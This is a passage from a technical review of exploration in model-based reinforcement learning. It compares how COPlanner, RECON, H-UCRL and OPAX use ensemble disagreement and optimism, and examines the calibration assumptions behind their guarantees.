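When COPlanner is added to MBPO, $\alpha$ is $+1$ for real actions and $-2$ for imagined ones. Suppose a familiar action has a total predicted reward of 5 and a total disagreement of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a reward of 4 and a disagreement of 2. In the real environment, their scores are 5.5 and 6, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar action. In imagination, their scores are 4 and 0, so it chooses the familiar one.

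COPlanner raised MBPO's average performance by 17% on eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks and by 33% on four Gym tasks, with eight runs each. Wang and colleagues then tested exploration and caution separately on four tasks, two with MBPO and two with DreamerV3. Combining them worked best, but exploration alone clearly helped on all four tasks. Caution alone helped less and slowed early learning on Hopper Hop. In one run on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the agent that was only cautious never learned an effective policy.

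So on these tasks, reducing the model's errors seems to have mattered more than avoiding them. Wang and colleagues also report less disagreement in the imagined data, which they take as a sign that model errors did less harm. But the planner selects for low disagreement, so disagreement would fall even if the errors didn't. Their measurements of prediction error are better evidence. COPlanner's prediction error was lower on two tasks with physical states. On two image tasks, it was higher at first, while the agent collected more varied data, and later fell below DreamerV3's.

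### A separate explorer that stays recoverable

RECON, the agent in *Beyond Conservatism*, uses two policies. It learns by imitation, so it gets demonstrations from an expert instead of a task reward. A network called the discriminator gives each state and action a score $D$ for how much it resembles the expert's behaviour. The main policy and the explorer share a world model but have different rewards:

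$$r_{\text{main}}=D-10\,u,\qquad r_{\text{explorer}}=D+10\,u\,G.$$

$G$ measures recoverability on a scale from 0 to 1. At the end of each imagined exploration, the main policy takes over for five imagined steps. $G$ is high if the discriminator's score returns to the main policy's usual level during the last three steps. A robot that has drifted towards a wall and can steer away gets most of the bonus, but one that has fallen over gets almost none.

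In a 500-step real episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in 15 short bursts, and the main policy acts for the rest. Only the main policy runs after training. CMIL, an earlier imitation agent, has the same cautious main policy but no explorer, so comparing the two agents mainly tests the effect of how they collect data.

Over three runs, RECON raised success from 41% to 100% in PointMaze, a navigation task, and from 30% to 70% at closing a tap with a robot arm. Its return on Walker Run rose from 421 to 594. Results on the other five tasks changed little, and on one, success fell from 75% to 70%.

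Removing $G$ tests whether disagreement alone is a good enough guide. Because $G$ also makes the bonus smaller, Chen, Wang and colleagues halved the bonus weight when they removed it. Without $G$, the agent could learn as quickly at first but did worse later, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze. It also reduced uncertainty about the main policy's own transitions less efficiently than an agent with no disagreement term. Much of what it explored was new but of little use for the task.

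*Beyond Conservatism* also compares disagreement with error on PointMaze, sorting held-out cases into ten groups by disagreement and measuring each group's error after 15 imagined steps. Close to the expert's data, groups with more disagreement generally had larger errors. Farther away, the relationship was weaker, and more disagreement didn't always mean more error. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement can rank places to explore but isn't a calibrated estimate of error. However, the explorer is meant to work just outside the expert's data, where the ranking was weaker.

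The recoverability estimate has a similar weakness because it comes from the same world model. If imagined rollouts drift back to familiar states, as Berger and colleagues suggest, $G$ will be too high. But in RECON's tests, predicted recovery correlated strongly with real recovery. The expert's data may also keep the explorer away from the worst cases.

On the expert's trajectories, RECON's model had 7% to 38% smaller 15-step errors than CMIL's in six of eight tasks, and about the same errors in the other two. Each model's error is computed in its own latent space, so part of the difference could come from the two spaces having different scales.

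### Optimism, and what its guarantees assume

An agent can also seek uncertainty only where it might pay off. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, introduced H-UCRL, which plans with the most favourable dynamics that its uncertainty allows. Let $\mu$ be the ensemble's mean prediction and $\sigma$ its epistemic standard deviation. Ignoring random noise, and taking each coordinate separately, the planner assumes that the next state is

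$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta,\qquad -1\le\eta\le 1,$$

and chooses $\eta$ as well as the action. It can pretend to steer the outcome, but only within an interval of $\beta\sigma$ on either side of the mean.

Suppose the corridor is worth 6 and the best outcome the intervals allow for the ramp is 8. The agent tries the ramp. If that narrows the intervals and the ramp's best outcome falls to 5, the agent goes back to the corridor. It never visits a dusty corner whose best outcome is 4, however much the members disagree about it. The agent isn't rewarded for disagreement itself, so many false alarms don't affect what it does.

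Curi and colleagues tested this on a pendulum task that gives a reward only when the pendulum is upright and penalizes use of the motor. With no penalty, H-UCRL did no better than an agent that averages over the uncertainty, as PETS does. With the largest penalty, only H-UCRL learned to swing the pendulum up. The averaging agent kept still because the reward it expected from trying was smaller than the penalty. H-UCRL also learned faster on Half Cheetah, even without a penalty, but had no advantage on two robot-arm tasks with rewards that guide the arm all the way to the goal.

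OPAX, from Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, uses the same optimistic planning without a task. Its reward at each step is the sum over the coordinates of the state of

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\right),$$

which limits how much the agent can learn from that step. The planner chooses both the actions and the favourable outcomes that would lead to the most informative states. After this phase, the designer supplies a task and the agent plans with the mean prediction.

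Both methods come with guarantees, and both guarantees assume calibration. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f$ must satisfy

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_t(s,a)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(s,a)$$

in every coordinate, for every state and action, after every episode $t$. This is stronger than the calibration in Singh's tests, where a correct interval could still miss 32% of the errors.

Curi and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian process models and suitably smooth dynamics, H-UCRL's average loss compared with the best policy goes to zero. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with certain Gaussian processes, OPAX's uncertainty goes to zero at every state and action the agent can reach. Because the model is calibrated, its error goes to zero there too.

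The assumption rules out the errors that ensembles miss. When the cart in the earlier example hits ice, the members' spread is 0.07 metres and the error of their mean is 1 metre, so $\beta$ has to be more than 14. If the members agree exactly and are wrong, no $\beta$ is large enough. A larger $\beta$ also loosens H-UCRL's general bound, which contains $\beta^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, doubling $\beta$ multiplies the bound by more than 1,000.

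Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks aren't calibrated in general, and suggest recalibrating them. But a correction like Malik and colleagues' makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies only on average, in data the agent already has. H-UCRL's guarantee needs an interval that holds everywhere at once. Its results with ensembles are therefore evidence that optimism can work in practice, but not that the guarantee applies.

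### Separate policies, separate phases or one objective?

No arrangement is clearly best, and none of these papers compares all three in the same agent. In ablations of COPlanner and of the agent by Liu and colleagues, seeking and avoiding disagreement together worked better than either alone. RECON shows that adding an explorer can help an agent that is already cautious.

COPlanner needs only one policy to both seek and avoid disagreement, and using two doesn't guarantee success. Wang and colleagues tested a DreamerV3 agent with a separate explorer, which maximised the task reward plus Plan2Explore's bonus. This agent did about as well as plain DreamerV3 on most tasks and worse than COPlanner overall. RECON's explorer was more successful, perhaps because the gate keeps it close to where the main policy goes. COPlanner has a similar restriction, because it can only choose among actions that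 its policy proposes.

Separate phases make most sense when the agent will face several tasks. Sukhija and colleagues found that, over ten runs, OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained on and did much better on new ones. Explorers that planned with the mean prediction or with PETS's sampling usually did about as well as OPAX, so optimism wasn't the main reason. For one difficult task, a phase of pure exploration can waste too much data. Chen, Shi and colleagues found that pure exploration gave much worse results than pursuing the task reward, both on Quadruped Run and on a pick-and-place task. On Quadruped Run, collecting data with an equal mix of task reward and disagreement could beat the task reward alone, but the best mix varied by task.

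All of these arrangements depend on disagreement, so none is designed to find errors that every ensemble member shares. Chen, Shi and colleagues tried a trigger that can respond to such errors because it uses real outcomes. Every 5,000 steps, their agent runs its policy for four real episodes and compares the model's prediction loss on them with its loss on stored data. If the ratio is above 1.35, the agent collects 2,000 more steps with that policy. This roughly matched the results of adding 10% new data on a fixed schedule, but added only about 6%. However, the test episodes require extra interaction with the environment, and they reveal errors only where the current policy goes.
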